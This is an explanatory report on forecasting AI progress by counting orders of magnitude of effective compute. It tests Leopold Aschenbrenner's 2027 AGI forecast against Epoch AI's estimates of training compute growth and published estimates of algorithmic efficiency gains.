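# Forecasting AI by counting orders of magnitude of effective compute

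## The forecast and the ideas it uses

Counting orders of magnitude of effective compute is a way of forecasting how capable AI systems will become. A forecaster estimates how fast developers are increasing the computation used to train their largest models and how fast better methods are making each unit of computation go further. The forecaster combines the two into one growth rate, measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, then counts how many OOMs a past period of progress took and works out when developers will have added that many again. The period used is usually the one between GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and GPT-4, which followed in 2023.

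Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known version of this forecast in June 2024 as *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of his online essay *Situational Awareness*. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he means a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He expected effective compute to grow by about five orders of magnitude (OOMs), a factor of 100,000, between GPT-4 and the end of 2027, and thought AGI by then was "strikingly plausible". That date is now about a year away, so there is evidence on most parts of the argument.

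The argument is a chain of six steps. The table gives Aschenbrenner's version of each, with the later sections that test it.

| Step | Aschenbrenner's version | Sections that test it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Count the growth in training compute | About 0.5 OOMs a year; 2 to 3 OOMs by the end of 2027 | Growth in physical training compute since GPT-2 |
| 2. Count the growth in algorithmic efficiency | About 0.5 OOMs a year; 1 to 3 OOMs by the end of 2027 | How the growth of algorithmic efficiency is estimated; Whether efficiency gains come from new algorithms, better data or scale itself |
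| 3. Add the two on a logarithmic scale | 3 to 6 OOMs, best guess about 5 | Adding the two: the forecast for 2027 and the count so far; Improvements that are hard to express as compute |
| 4. Assume that equal numbers of OOMs bring equal gains in capability | GPT-2 to GPT-4 took 4.5 to 6 OOMs, so a similar number should bring a similar jump | How large the GPT-2-to-GPT-4 jump was in capability; What scaling laws imply about each further order of magnitude; What measured gains per order of magnitude show |
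| 5. Judge that one more such jump reaches the level of an AI researcher | From a "smart high-schooler" to PhDs and experts | Whether a second jump would produce automated AI researchers |
| 6. Convert the OOMs into dates | The end of 2027 | From orders of magnitude to dates |
| The chain as a whole | | What the method can and cannot forecast |

The counts of compute and efficiency are measurements, and better data can shrink their errors. The assumption of equal gains is a generalisation from a handful of past models. The judgement about AI researchers cannot be derived from a trend line, because it depends on what the job demands and on what a larger model would still lack. If developers add compute more slowly than Aschenbrenner assumed, the same jump arrives later. But if further OOMs stop producing comparable gains, or if the job is harder than it looks, the jump itself will differ from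 the one he forecast.

### Training runs, FLOP and scaling laws

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, of which the largest models have trillions. Developers set the parameters in a training run. Software splits a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. The training program compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Pretraining is this process repeated over trillions of tokens. Meta pretrained its model Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion.

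In post-training, developers train the model further on sample answers, human ratings of its output or problems with checkable solutions, so that it follows instructions or works through a question step by step. Improvements increasingly come from this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's International AI Safety Report.

Computation is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP in its final training run. It grows with the product of parameters and tokens, so doubling both roughly quadruples it. The research institute Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4 took between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. According to *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation would affect the economy, one Nvidia H100 chip costs roughly $30,000 and can perform about 3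 × 10²² FLOP in a year. GPT-4's training is therefore equivalent to roughly 270 to 1,300 of these chips running at full capacity for a year. Training compute excludes inference, the computation needed to run the finished model for users.

Scaling laws are the reason to expect regular improvement from more compute. Researchers train a series of models of increasing size and record each one's loss, meaning its average prediction error on text. When they plot loss against training compute, the points fall close to a smooth curve, and a scaling law is a formula for that curve. No amount of compute would remove all of the loss, but each tenfold increase cuts the removable part by about the same proportion. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found this pattern in language models in 2020, across several OOMs of compute.

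A lower loss does not necessarily make a model more useful, however, and equal proportional cuts in loss become smaller in absolute terms as the loss falls. Aschenbrenner knew this objection and replied that performance on practical tests also follows smooth trends if one picks the right graph. He pointed to OpenAI's results on coding problems, which followed a steady trend over six OOMs of compute in the run-up to GPT-4. His fourth step relies much more on that reply than on the scaling laws themselves.

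### Effective compute, and why multipliers add

Training compute alone is an incomplete measure of AI progress because developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less of it. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. Effective compute combines training compute and algorithmic efficiency.

**Effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a reference date**

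Effective compute is the amount of compute that older methods would have needed to match a new model. Epoch AI explains the idea with a graph in a newsletter post on software progress. A line on the graph shows how capability rises with training compute under the old methods. A better method shifts the line to the left, because each level of capability takes less compute, and the size of the shift is the efficiency gain. In a 2020 summary of its research on the subject, OpenAI compared adjusting compute for efficiency gains to adjusting dollars for inflation, since a fixed amount of compute accomplished more in 2019 than in 2012.

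Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP. Some years later, it trains another with 10²⁵ FLOP, using improved methods that need only a tenth of the compute for any given result. The new model is as good as one that the old methods would have produced with 10²⁶ FLOP. The two tenfold gains multiply, so effective compute has grown by a factor of 100.

Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power to which one must raise 10 to get it, so a factor of 10 counts as 1 OOM and a factor of 100 as 2:

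log₁₀(10 × 10) = log₁₀ 10 + log₁₀ 10 = 1 + 1 = 2 OOMs

Fractions of an OOM work the same way. Half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten, so two such gains multiply to ten, or one full OOM. If training compute and efficiency each grow by half an OOM a year, effective compute grows tenfold a year.

Adding the OOMs together treats an OOM from better methods as interchangeable with an OOM from more chips. It also assumes that the older methods could have reached the new result with enough compute, which is sometimes doubtful. Hernandez and Brown, whose 2020 paper introduced the measure in roughly its present form, considered what it would have taken to scale up DQN, an early game-playing system, until it played Go as well as DeepMind's AlphaGo. They guessed at a factor of 1,000 or more, and warned that such comparisons can produce an astronomical number without much meaning.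 Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, greatly reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability. But as Epoch AI notes, a developer whose largest run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP cannot use distillation to get a better model out of another 10²⁵. In *GATE*, Epoch AI's researchers still use effective compute as their main input, arguing that few other quantities predict AI progress as well. They acknowledge that it reduces algorithmic progress to one dimension and leaves out the supply of data.

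### From a measurement to a forecast

Decades ago, Hans Moravec, I. J. Good and Ray Kurzweil anticipated large breakthroughs in machine intelligence once hardware passed certain thresholds. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) added a way to put algorithms on the same scale as hardware. Hernandez and Brown, working at OpenAI, measured the compute needed to train an image classifier to the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the modern interest in the field, and found that this compute requirement had fallen 44-fold by 2019.

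Hernandez and Brown then combined their efficiency figure with earlier work at OpenAI, which had found that the compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied this by their 25-fold efficiency gain over the same years to get a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute, or about 6.9 OOMs (5.5 from compute plus 1.4 from efficiency). They called this part of the paper more speculative than the rest. Their efficiency figure came from one image recognition task, and they applied it to the largest experiments of any kind, including game-playing systems. They thought 25-fold was probably too low, and they declined to comment on whether any of the trends would continue.

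Tom Davidson built a forecast on effective compute in a 2023 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He split physical compute into the FLOP that a dollar buys and the dollars that developers spend, so his forecast adds three growth rates instead of two. He then estimated how much more effective compute it would take to train an AI that could readily perform all cognitive tasks than to train one that could perform a fifth of them, weighted by economic value. His best guess was 4 OOMs, though he found anything from 1 to 8 plausible. If effective compute grew by an average of 0.5 OOMs a year, a 4-OOM increase would take eight years. His fuller model, in which partly automated research speeds up later research, gave about five years in his best-guess scenario and a median of about three years across many simulations with varied inputs.

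Aschenbrenner also divides a distance in OOMs by a speed in OOMs per year, and the two approaches are related. Davidson credited Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI forecasting, with many of the core ideas and thanked Aschenbrenner, among others, for feedback. They measure the distance differently. Davidson took his estimate of the compute needed for AGI from Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors model, which starts from comparisons with the human brain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a survey, objects that nobody has demonstrated the assumed link between brain-sized compute and AGI, and that neither model has had systematic independent replication. Aschenbrenner instead uses the distance between GPT-2 and GPT-4. People have used both and can compare them, but he has to assume that the distance from GPT-4 to a working AI researcher is about the same.

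### Aschenbrenner and the essay

Aschenbrenner was born in Germany and graduated from Columbia University at 19. Goldman (2025) reports in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* that he worked at the FTX Future Fund, a charity that collapsed with its parent cryptocurrency exchange in November 2022. The following year he joined an OpenAI team that studied how to control systems smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, citing a leak of internal information. Aschenbrenner says he was fired over a memo in which he criticised the company's security, which OpenAI denies. His 165-page essay came out two months after he was fired. In its later parts, he argues that the United States must win a race with China to superintelligence and that the US government will eventually nationalise the research, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a digest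 on the Effective Altruism Forum. An AI governance expert told Goldman that the ideas were already common wisdom inside the leading labs and that Aschenbrenner's achievement was to package them. If so, the forecast is worth testing as a record of what many insiders believed in 2024.

Aschenbrenner has also had a financial stake in the forecast. Around the time of the essay he launched a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, to invest in companies that would benefit from AI, with Shulman as director of research. The fund nearly collapsed in July 2026. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that it had grown to $45 billion and was left with $10 billion after a fall in chip stocks forced it to sell most of its public holdings. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* gives the earlier figure as more than $20 billion. Heavy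 borrowing turned the fall in chip stocks into a crisis for the fund, so the episode is poor evidence about how fast effective compute is growing.

In the essay, Aschenbrenner called it strikingly plausible that models would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027. Later he wrote more boldly that "We are on course for AGI by 2027" and extended the claim to basically every job that people can do remotely. The narrower claim about AI researchers matters more to his forecast, because he expected automated researchers to solve whatever problems remained, perhaps fitting a decade of algorithmic progress into a year. He also said that the error bars were large. His main worry was data, because developers had already used much of the internet's text, and without new methods he saw "a very real chance things stall out". Progress might also stop at expert chatbots that never become independent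 workers, or the long trends might break. On the other hand, a breakthrough in letting models think for longer could bring AGI sooner. He still expected the labs to get past the data problem, because they had gotten past earlier problems, people inside them were optimistic, and his intuition was that models could learn far more from each page than they did.

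## Growth in physical training compute since GPT-2

Physical training compute has more evidence behind it than any other input to Aschenbrenner's forecast. Even so, most of the figures are estimates by outsiders, mainly Epoch AI, because the leading labs now disclose little about their best models. Developers used to publish enough detail for anyone to calculate a model's training compute, and some still do.

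### How outsiders estimate training compute

If a developer discloses a model's size and the amount of text in its training run, the calculation takes one line:

**Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on a little over 15 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI lists it at 3.8 × 10²⁵. Many newer models activate only some of their parameters for each token, so only the active ones count toward the total.

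When a developer keeps the size secret, outsiders can sometimes start from the hardware instead:

**Training compute ≈ chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation**

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from other chips, and large runs typically achieve 30% to 50%, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the institute's methods. Leaked data suggest that GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, as the news site Transformer reports in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* An A100 can perform about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second at its peak, so at 30% to 50% utilisation the run used between 1.7 × 10²⁵ and 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's central estimate is 2.1 × 10²⁵.

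For some models, outsiders know neither the size nor the hardware, so Epoch AI estimates training compute from test scores. For each test, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that corresponds to the undisclosed model's score. Its figure for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, comes from this method. When Epoch AI tried the method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. DeepSeek-V2, for example, took 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴. The method assumes that more compute makes models more capable, so its estimates cannot be used as evidence for that claim, and Epoch AI tells researchers to leave them out of any study of the relationship.

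Epoch AI grades its training compute estimates by how much guesswork went into them. The 90% confidence interval is a factor of 3 either way for the best-documented models, a factor of 10 when the estimate requires an ambiguous assumption, and a factor of 31 when it relies on plausible ranges for undisclosed details. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of the last group. Taken literally, that would put GPT-4's training compute anywhere from 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This range seems too wide, because the leaked chip count, if correct, narrows it to a factor of about two.

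Revisions are a better guide to the size of the errors. In mid-2025, Epoch AI estimated GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, then more than tripled the estimate to 2.1 × 10²⁶ a few months later. Its estimate for xAI's Grok 3 fell from 4.6 × 10²⁶ to 3.5 × 10²⁶, even though it had classed the earlier figure as high-precision. A threefold error is about half an OOM, or a year of growth at Aschenbrenner's rate, so estimates for one or two models cannot show whether growth sped up or slowed down in a particular year. A trend fitted to dozens of models is more reliable, provided the errors are not all in the same direction.

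### The jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4

Aschenbrenner took his compute figures from Epoch AI, which has since revised them. The table compares the figures in *Situational Awareness* with Epoch AI's revised figures.

| | Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Epoch AI, later figures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | 4 × 10²¹ FLOP | 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
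| Growth, GPT-2 to GPT-3 | About 2 OOMs | 2.2 OOMs |
| Growth, GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 1.5 to 2 OOMs | 1.8 OOMs |
| Growth, GPT-2 to GPT-4 | 3,000 to 10,000 times (3.5 to 4 OOMs) | 11,000 times (4.0 OOMs) |

The lower end of Aschenbrenner's range, 3,000, is slightly high. It comes from combining his rounded steps, whereas dividing his lowest figure for GPT-4 by his figure for GPT-2 gives 2,000. But Epoch AI has since halved its estimate for GPT-2, which raises the total increase to just above the top of his range. Physical training compute therefore grew by about 4 OOMs from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which supports his account.

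More than half of those OOMs came in the first 15 months. Between GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI increased training compute about 160-fold, a pace of 1.7 OOMs a year. The increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was smaller and took almost three years, a pace of about 0.65 OOMs a year.

OpenAI could move so fast at first because GPT-2 was a small experiment by the standards of its day. An image classifier from 2018 had taken 8.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, more than four times as much as GPT-2, and Google's translation system of 2016 had taken 6.6 × 10²¹. Other developers were also scaling up their language models quickly, with Google's T5-11B reaching 3.3 × 10²² FLOP in October 2019 and its chatbot Meena reaching 1.1 × 10²³ in January 2020. GPT-3 therefore used only about three times as much compute as the largest run before it. Aschenbrenner calls the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 an overhang, because OpenAI went from a small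 experiment to filling an entire data centre. It could do that only once, so GPT-4 needed a new and much bigger cluster, and he treats building such clusters as normal from then on.

The wider data fit this account. Epoch AI found in 2024 that the training compute of the ten largest language models grew very quickly until about mid-2020, when they caught up with the largest AI models of other kinds, and by about 5 times a year afterwards. It also found that growth slowed among the largest models of all kinds around 2018. A possible reason is that training runs above roughly 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters, though Epoch AI was not confident in that explanation.

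Despite the overhang, the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 is still a usable measure of distance, because a model trained with 10,000 times more compute is equally capable whether its developer took one year or ten to get there. But the four years that the jump took are a poor guide to how long the next one will take. Over those years OpenAI's training compute grew by about 1 OOM a year, twice the rate that Aschenbrenner assumed for the future. Another 4 OOMs of physical compute after GPT-4 would arrive in 2031 at 0.5 OOMs a year, or around the end of 2028 at 0.7 OOMs a year.

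Aschenbrenner projected only 2 to 3 OOMs of growth in physical compute between GPT-4 and the end of 2027, rightly not extending the faster rate. This is less than the growth in the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so a second jump of equal size by 2027 needs a larger share to come from algorithmic efficiency.

### How fast compute grows, and why

Aschenbrenner put the trend in training compute for frontier systems over the previous decade and a half at 0.5 OOMs a year, or about 3.2 times. He cited Epoch AI, whose own estimates were higher. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI recommended an estimate of 4 to 5 times a year, or 0.6 to 0.7 OOMs. In November 2026, its regularly updated dashboard, *Trends in AI*, gave 5 times a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6 times.

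Over the 4.8 years from GPT-4 to the end of 2027, growth of 0.5 OOMs a year adds 2.4 OOMs, and growth of 0.7 adds 3.4. The largest training run would be ten times larger at the faster rate.

The higher rates also fit the past better. Epoch AI checked its rates by projecting from GPT-3 to the release of GPT-4. Growth of 4 times a year gave about 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and growth of 5 times a year gave about 3 × 10²⁵, one below and one above the currently estimated figure for GPT-4. Aschenbrenner's rate would have given about 8 × 10²⁴, less than half that figure. On the 2024 evidence, his estimate of compute growth was conservative.

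Training compute can grow because developers use more chips, run them for longer or buy faster ones. Epoch AI measured all three in the largest models since 2018:

| Source of growth | Growth per year | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|
| More chips in each run | 1.69 times | 0.23 |
| Longer training runs | 1.53 times | 0.18 |
| Faster chips | 1.41 times | 0.15 |

The three growth rates multiply to about 3.6 times a year, a little less than the 4.2 times that Epoch AI measured directly for training compute. The gap arises because many models have data on only one or two of the three. Better utilisation may add a further factor of perhaps 1.1 a year, but Epoch AI had utilisation figures for only 22 models.

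Faster chips account for only about a quarter of the growth. Aschenbrenner makes the same point by comparing the trend with Moore's Law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, which he puts at 1 to 1.5 OOMs a decade even in its best years. Faster chips have contributed 0.15 OOMs a year, or 1.5 a decade, which matches the top of that range. Most of the rest comes from higher spending. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training has grown about 3.5 times a year, so continued growth depends on how much companies are willing and able to pay. Longer training runs also contribute, but only up to a limit. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and the trend would reach that length around 2027.

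### Training runs since GPT-4

Developers had trained models with more than ten times GPT-4's compute by early 2025. The estimates below come from Epoch AI, except for the last row.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | OOMs above GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 0.4 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 0.3 |
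| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 0.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Probably less than GPT-4.5 | Probably below 1.0 |
| Largest models of 2026 | 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ (one individual's estimate) | 1.8 |

The figure for GPT-4.5 is plausible but imprecise. For a study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the company trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation, those ranges imply a total of about 1 × 10²⁶ to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

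Grok 4 is the largest training run for which Epoch AI has a public estimate. Scaling up from what it knew about Grok 3, Epoch AI estimated that the run took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. At typical utilisation, that many hours would yield only 2.6 × 10²⁶ to 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the published figure of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP implies either an unusually efficient run or some use of faster, lower-precision arithmetic.

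The table also shows that the best models were often not the largest. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in the same month as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, used about a sixth of GPT-4.5's compute and a tenth of Grok 3's. Training compute therefore grew steadily through 2025 if we count the largest runs, but much less if we count the best models.

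### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI had trained each numbered GPT model with roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. GPT-5 broke that pattern and probably took less compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives the most detailed explanation, though it is an outside reconstruction of OpenAI's reasons.

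Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to train models to reason through problems, and tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. It also added little to the total, since post-training made up only about 1% of it. Epoch AI illustrates the saving with round numbers. If OpenAI spent $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training it, the new methods could have achieved the same overall performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies with the test.

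This explains why a smaller run could be good enough, but OpenAI could also have applied the new methods to a model as big as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time to do so. Post-training such a large model would have required many slower, more expensive experiments and a lot of high-quality data that OpenAI did not yet have. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were consistently ahead at coding, and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023. So OpenAI pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

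If Epoch AI is right, GPT-5 is weak evidence that compute has stopped mattering. The saving came from scaling up post-training, which had been given too little compute, and developers can exploit that only for a while. By one estimate, they could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining after eight months, and further increases would then take as much compute as any other kind of scaling. xAI was already moving in this direction with Grok 4. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that the company used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Epoch AI's estimates of total compute for the two models differ by a factor of only 1.4.

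Epoch AI therefore expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6, but said that shortages of good training data might prevent this. It also pointed out that training compute is becoming harder to define. A developer can use a large model to generate training data for a smaller one, and it is unclear whether the large model's compute should count towards the smaller model's total.

OpenAI also had a practical reason not to train a much larger model in early 2025. Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips, and probably more, when OpenAI had about 500,000 in total. Committing around half of its chips for three months, when it also needed chips for experiments and for serving users, "would be pretty irresponsible", Josh You said.

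The total supply of chips kept growing throughout. OpenAI's computing capacity rose about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That is about 0.6 OOMs a year, close to the long-run growth in compute used for training runs. But the usual measure of training compute covers only the final run, and Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to other experiments. Some of those experiments presumably led to the better methods behind GPT-5, but the measure excludes the compute they used.

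### The largest runs of 2026

There is little evidence on 2026. In September, Epoch AI still named Grok 4, by then more than a year old, as the largest known training run. A larger run may have gone unreported, since xAI and Musk have said more about their clusters than most of their competitors have. The growth rate of 5 times a year on Epoch AI's dashboard reflects the years before 2026 more than 2026 itself.

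The most specific estimate comes from a poster on an internet forum, who puts the largest models of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The poster guesses that this applies to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and possibly to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The estimate assumes 200,000 H100s, or an equivalent number of Amazon's chips, running for three months at 40% utilisation. Epoch AI's figures suggest that such a run was feasible. At the end of 2025 it would have used about an eighth of OpenAI's capacity or a sixth of Anthropic's, far less than the half that You had thought irresponsible a year earlier.

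The estimate's arithmetic is its weaker point. It assumes that developers train with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as the more usual 16-bit ones. Epoch AI counts every operation equally whatever its precision, so switching to 8-bit numbers can double a model's recorded compute without more chips or time. With 16-bit numbers, the same run would come to only about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The forum poster also puts GPT-4.5 at around 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times Epoch AI's estimate. If the 2026 figure is too high by the same factor, the largest new models took slightly less compute than Grok 4.

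Physical training compute has therefore grown by 1.4 OOMs since GPT-4 if no run has exceeded Grok 4, or by 1.8 OOMs if the forum estimate is right. Over the 3.7 years to December 2026, that is 0.4 to 0.5 OOMs a year, at or slightly below Aschenbrenner's rate. If the largest run had grown from GPT-4 at Epoch AI's rate of 5 times a year, it would now be about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, at least six times larger than any of these estimates. An undisclosed run of that size is hard to rule out entirely, but it would have been difficult. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has capacity equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s, and using all of it for three months of 16-bit training at 40% utilisation would provide only about 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

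## How the growth of algorithmic efficiency is estimated

Outsiders can estimate training compute by counting chips or parameters, but they have nothing comparable to count for algorithmic efficiency. Researchers instead measure how much AI performance has improved, estimate how much of the improvement came from extra compute, and attribute the rest to better methods. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compare this to how economists measure productivity. Economists subtract the contributions of extra labour and capital from output growth and treat the remainder as technical progress. Any error in the amounts subtracted carries over into the remainder, so a researcher who underestimates the contribution of compute will overestimate the contribution of algorithms.

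Aschenbrenner put the growth of algorithmic efficiency at 0.5 OOMs a year, a factor of about 3.2. Most published estimates have efficiency at least doubling each year, but they vary widely above that rate. Much of the variation comes from how each study separates the effect of compute from that of better methods.

### A scaling law that includes the calendar year

The standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They gathered results for more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and from their own tests of 25 models. About 231 of these, dating from 2012 to 2023, had the publication date, parameter count, training data size and score on one of three standard collections of text that the analysis required. The score measures how well a model predicts the text and converts directly into loss. To stop a few papers from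 dominating, they used at most three models from each paper, which removed about 50 more.

They started from a scaling law that researchers at DeepMind had published in 2022:

**Loss = E + A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ**

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the extra error from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra error from limited data. Researchers find the constants by fitting the formula to real models.

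Ho and colleagues then replaced N and D with effective parameters and effective data. These grow every year even if the real quantities stay the same, because newer methods get more out of each parameter and each token. For data:

**Effective data = D × e^(g × years since a reference date)**

The growth rate g is what they wanted to know, and they obtained it from two fitted coefficients. The scale coefficient, β, describes how quickly the data term shrinks as developers add data. The time coefficient describes how quickly the same term shrinks from one year to the next with no extra data. Dividing one by the other converts a year of progress into an equivalent amount of data:

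**g = time coefficient ÷ scale coefficient**

The same division works for parameters. With the coefficients that Ho and colleagues published, the calculation is:

| | Time coefficient | Scale coefficient | Growth rate g | Yearly factor (e^g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.004 | 0.068 | 0.06 | 1.06 |
| Data | 0.036 | 0.040 | 0.90 | 2.46 |

In the data row, a year of better methods shrinks the data term by about 3.5%. A developer using the old methods would need 2.46 times as much data for the same reduction, because the data term falls so slowly as data grows. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the two yearly factors multiply to give an efficiency gain of about 2.6 times a year. The growth rates add to 0.96, and the time in which the required compute halves is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by that sum:

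0.693 ÷ 0.96 = 0.72 years, or 8.7 months

The published halving time is 8.4 months, the median over many fits to resampled data, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means efficiency grows 2.7 times a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3, or 0.43 OOMs a year. People often round the halving time to eight months, which gives 2.8 times a year, or round the growth rate to 3 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year, citing a 2024 study.

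Almost all of the gain in this example comes from data, but that split is unreliable. Neither time coefficient differs significantly from zero on its own. Fits to resampled data that raise one tend to lower the other, so the total varies much less than either part. The total also stayed similar when the researchers changed the formula. The ten best-performing versions gave a median halving time of 7.8 months, although their combined interval ran from 1.5 to 17.6 months. Allowing for differences in how models split text into tokens gave 8.0 months.

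If the trend held from 2014 to 2023, better methods improved language models as much as 22,000 times more compute would have, a gain of 4.3 OOMs. Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation. In their data, no newer model matches an older one while using even 10,000 times less compute. They would not expect such a pair, because early researchers rarely trained language models with large amounts of compute, but the long-run total still has not been checked directly. The models in the dataset are also small by current standards. About 80% of those with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, and GPT-4 used roughly 2,000 times the top of that range.

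Work on image recognition gives similar or slower rates. Erdil and Besiroglu, who also worked on the language model study, introduced its statistical method in 2022 using ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They found that the required compute halved every 9 months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* expresses this as 0.4 OOMs a year and includes a separate multiplier in case progress towards more general AI has a different rate. Hernandez and Brown had earlier found a 44-fold gain on ImageNet, equivalent to a doubling about every 16 months. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) still uses this as the historical rate. It is slower than Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate but well inside their interval, so the two studies do not clearly conflict.

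### Whitfill's objection

The formula assumes that every developer's methods are equally good at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, finds this hard to believe, since it would mean, for example, that Anthropic, xAI and university researchers all had equally efficient algorithms in 2025. Differences between developers distort the estimate mainly if they are related to how much data each developer used. They probably are, because developers choose how much to scale up after seeing how well their methods work in smaller experiments.

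If the laboratories with the best methods also train on the most data, their models have a low loss for both reasons. The formula includes only the data, so the effect of better methods is counted as an effect of data. The scale coefficient is then too high, and because Ho and colleagues divide by it, their estimate of progress is too low.

The bias can also make the estimate of progress too high. A laboratory with better methods might already be ahead of its competitors and see no reason to pay for more data. Better methods would then go with less data, and the estimated scale coefficient would be too low. Whitfill simulated both cases with the real dataset sizes and dates, setting true data efficiency to grow 45% a year. The estimation method gave growth of 16.5% when the correlation between the quality of methods and the amount of data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

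Theory does not settle which case applies, so Whitfill used experiments in which researchers train models of different sizes with the same methods. In those experiments, the scale coefficient for data was about 0.37, compared with 0.04 in the observational study. If the experimental figure is right, the observational study overstated the growth rate in OOMs about ninefold. The corrected rate would be about 0.05 OOMs a year instead of 0.43, so efficiency would multiply by 1.1 each year instead of 2.7. Required compute would halve about every six years instead of every eight months.

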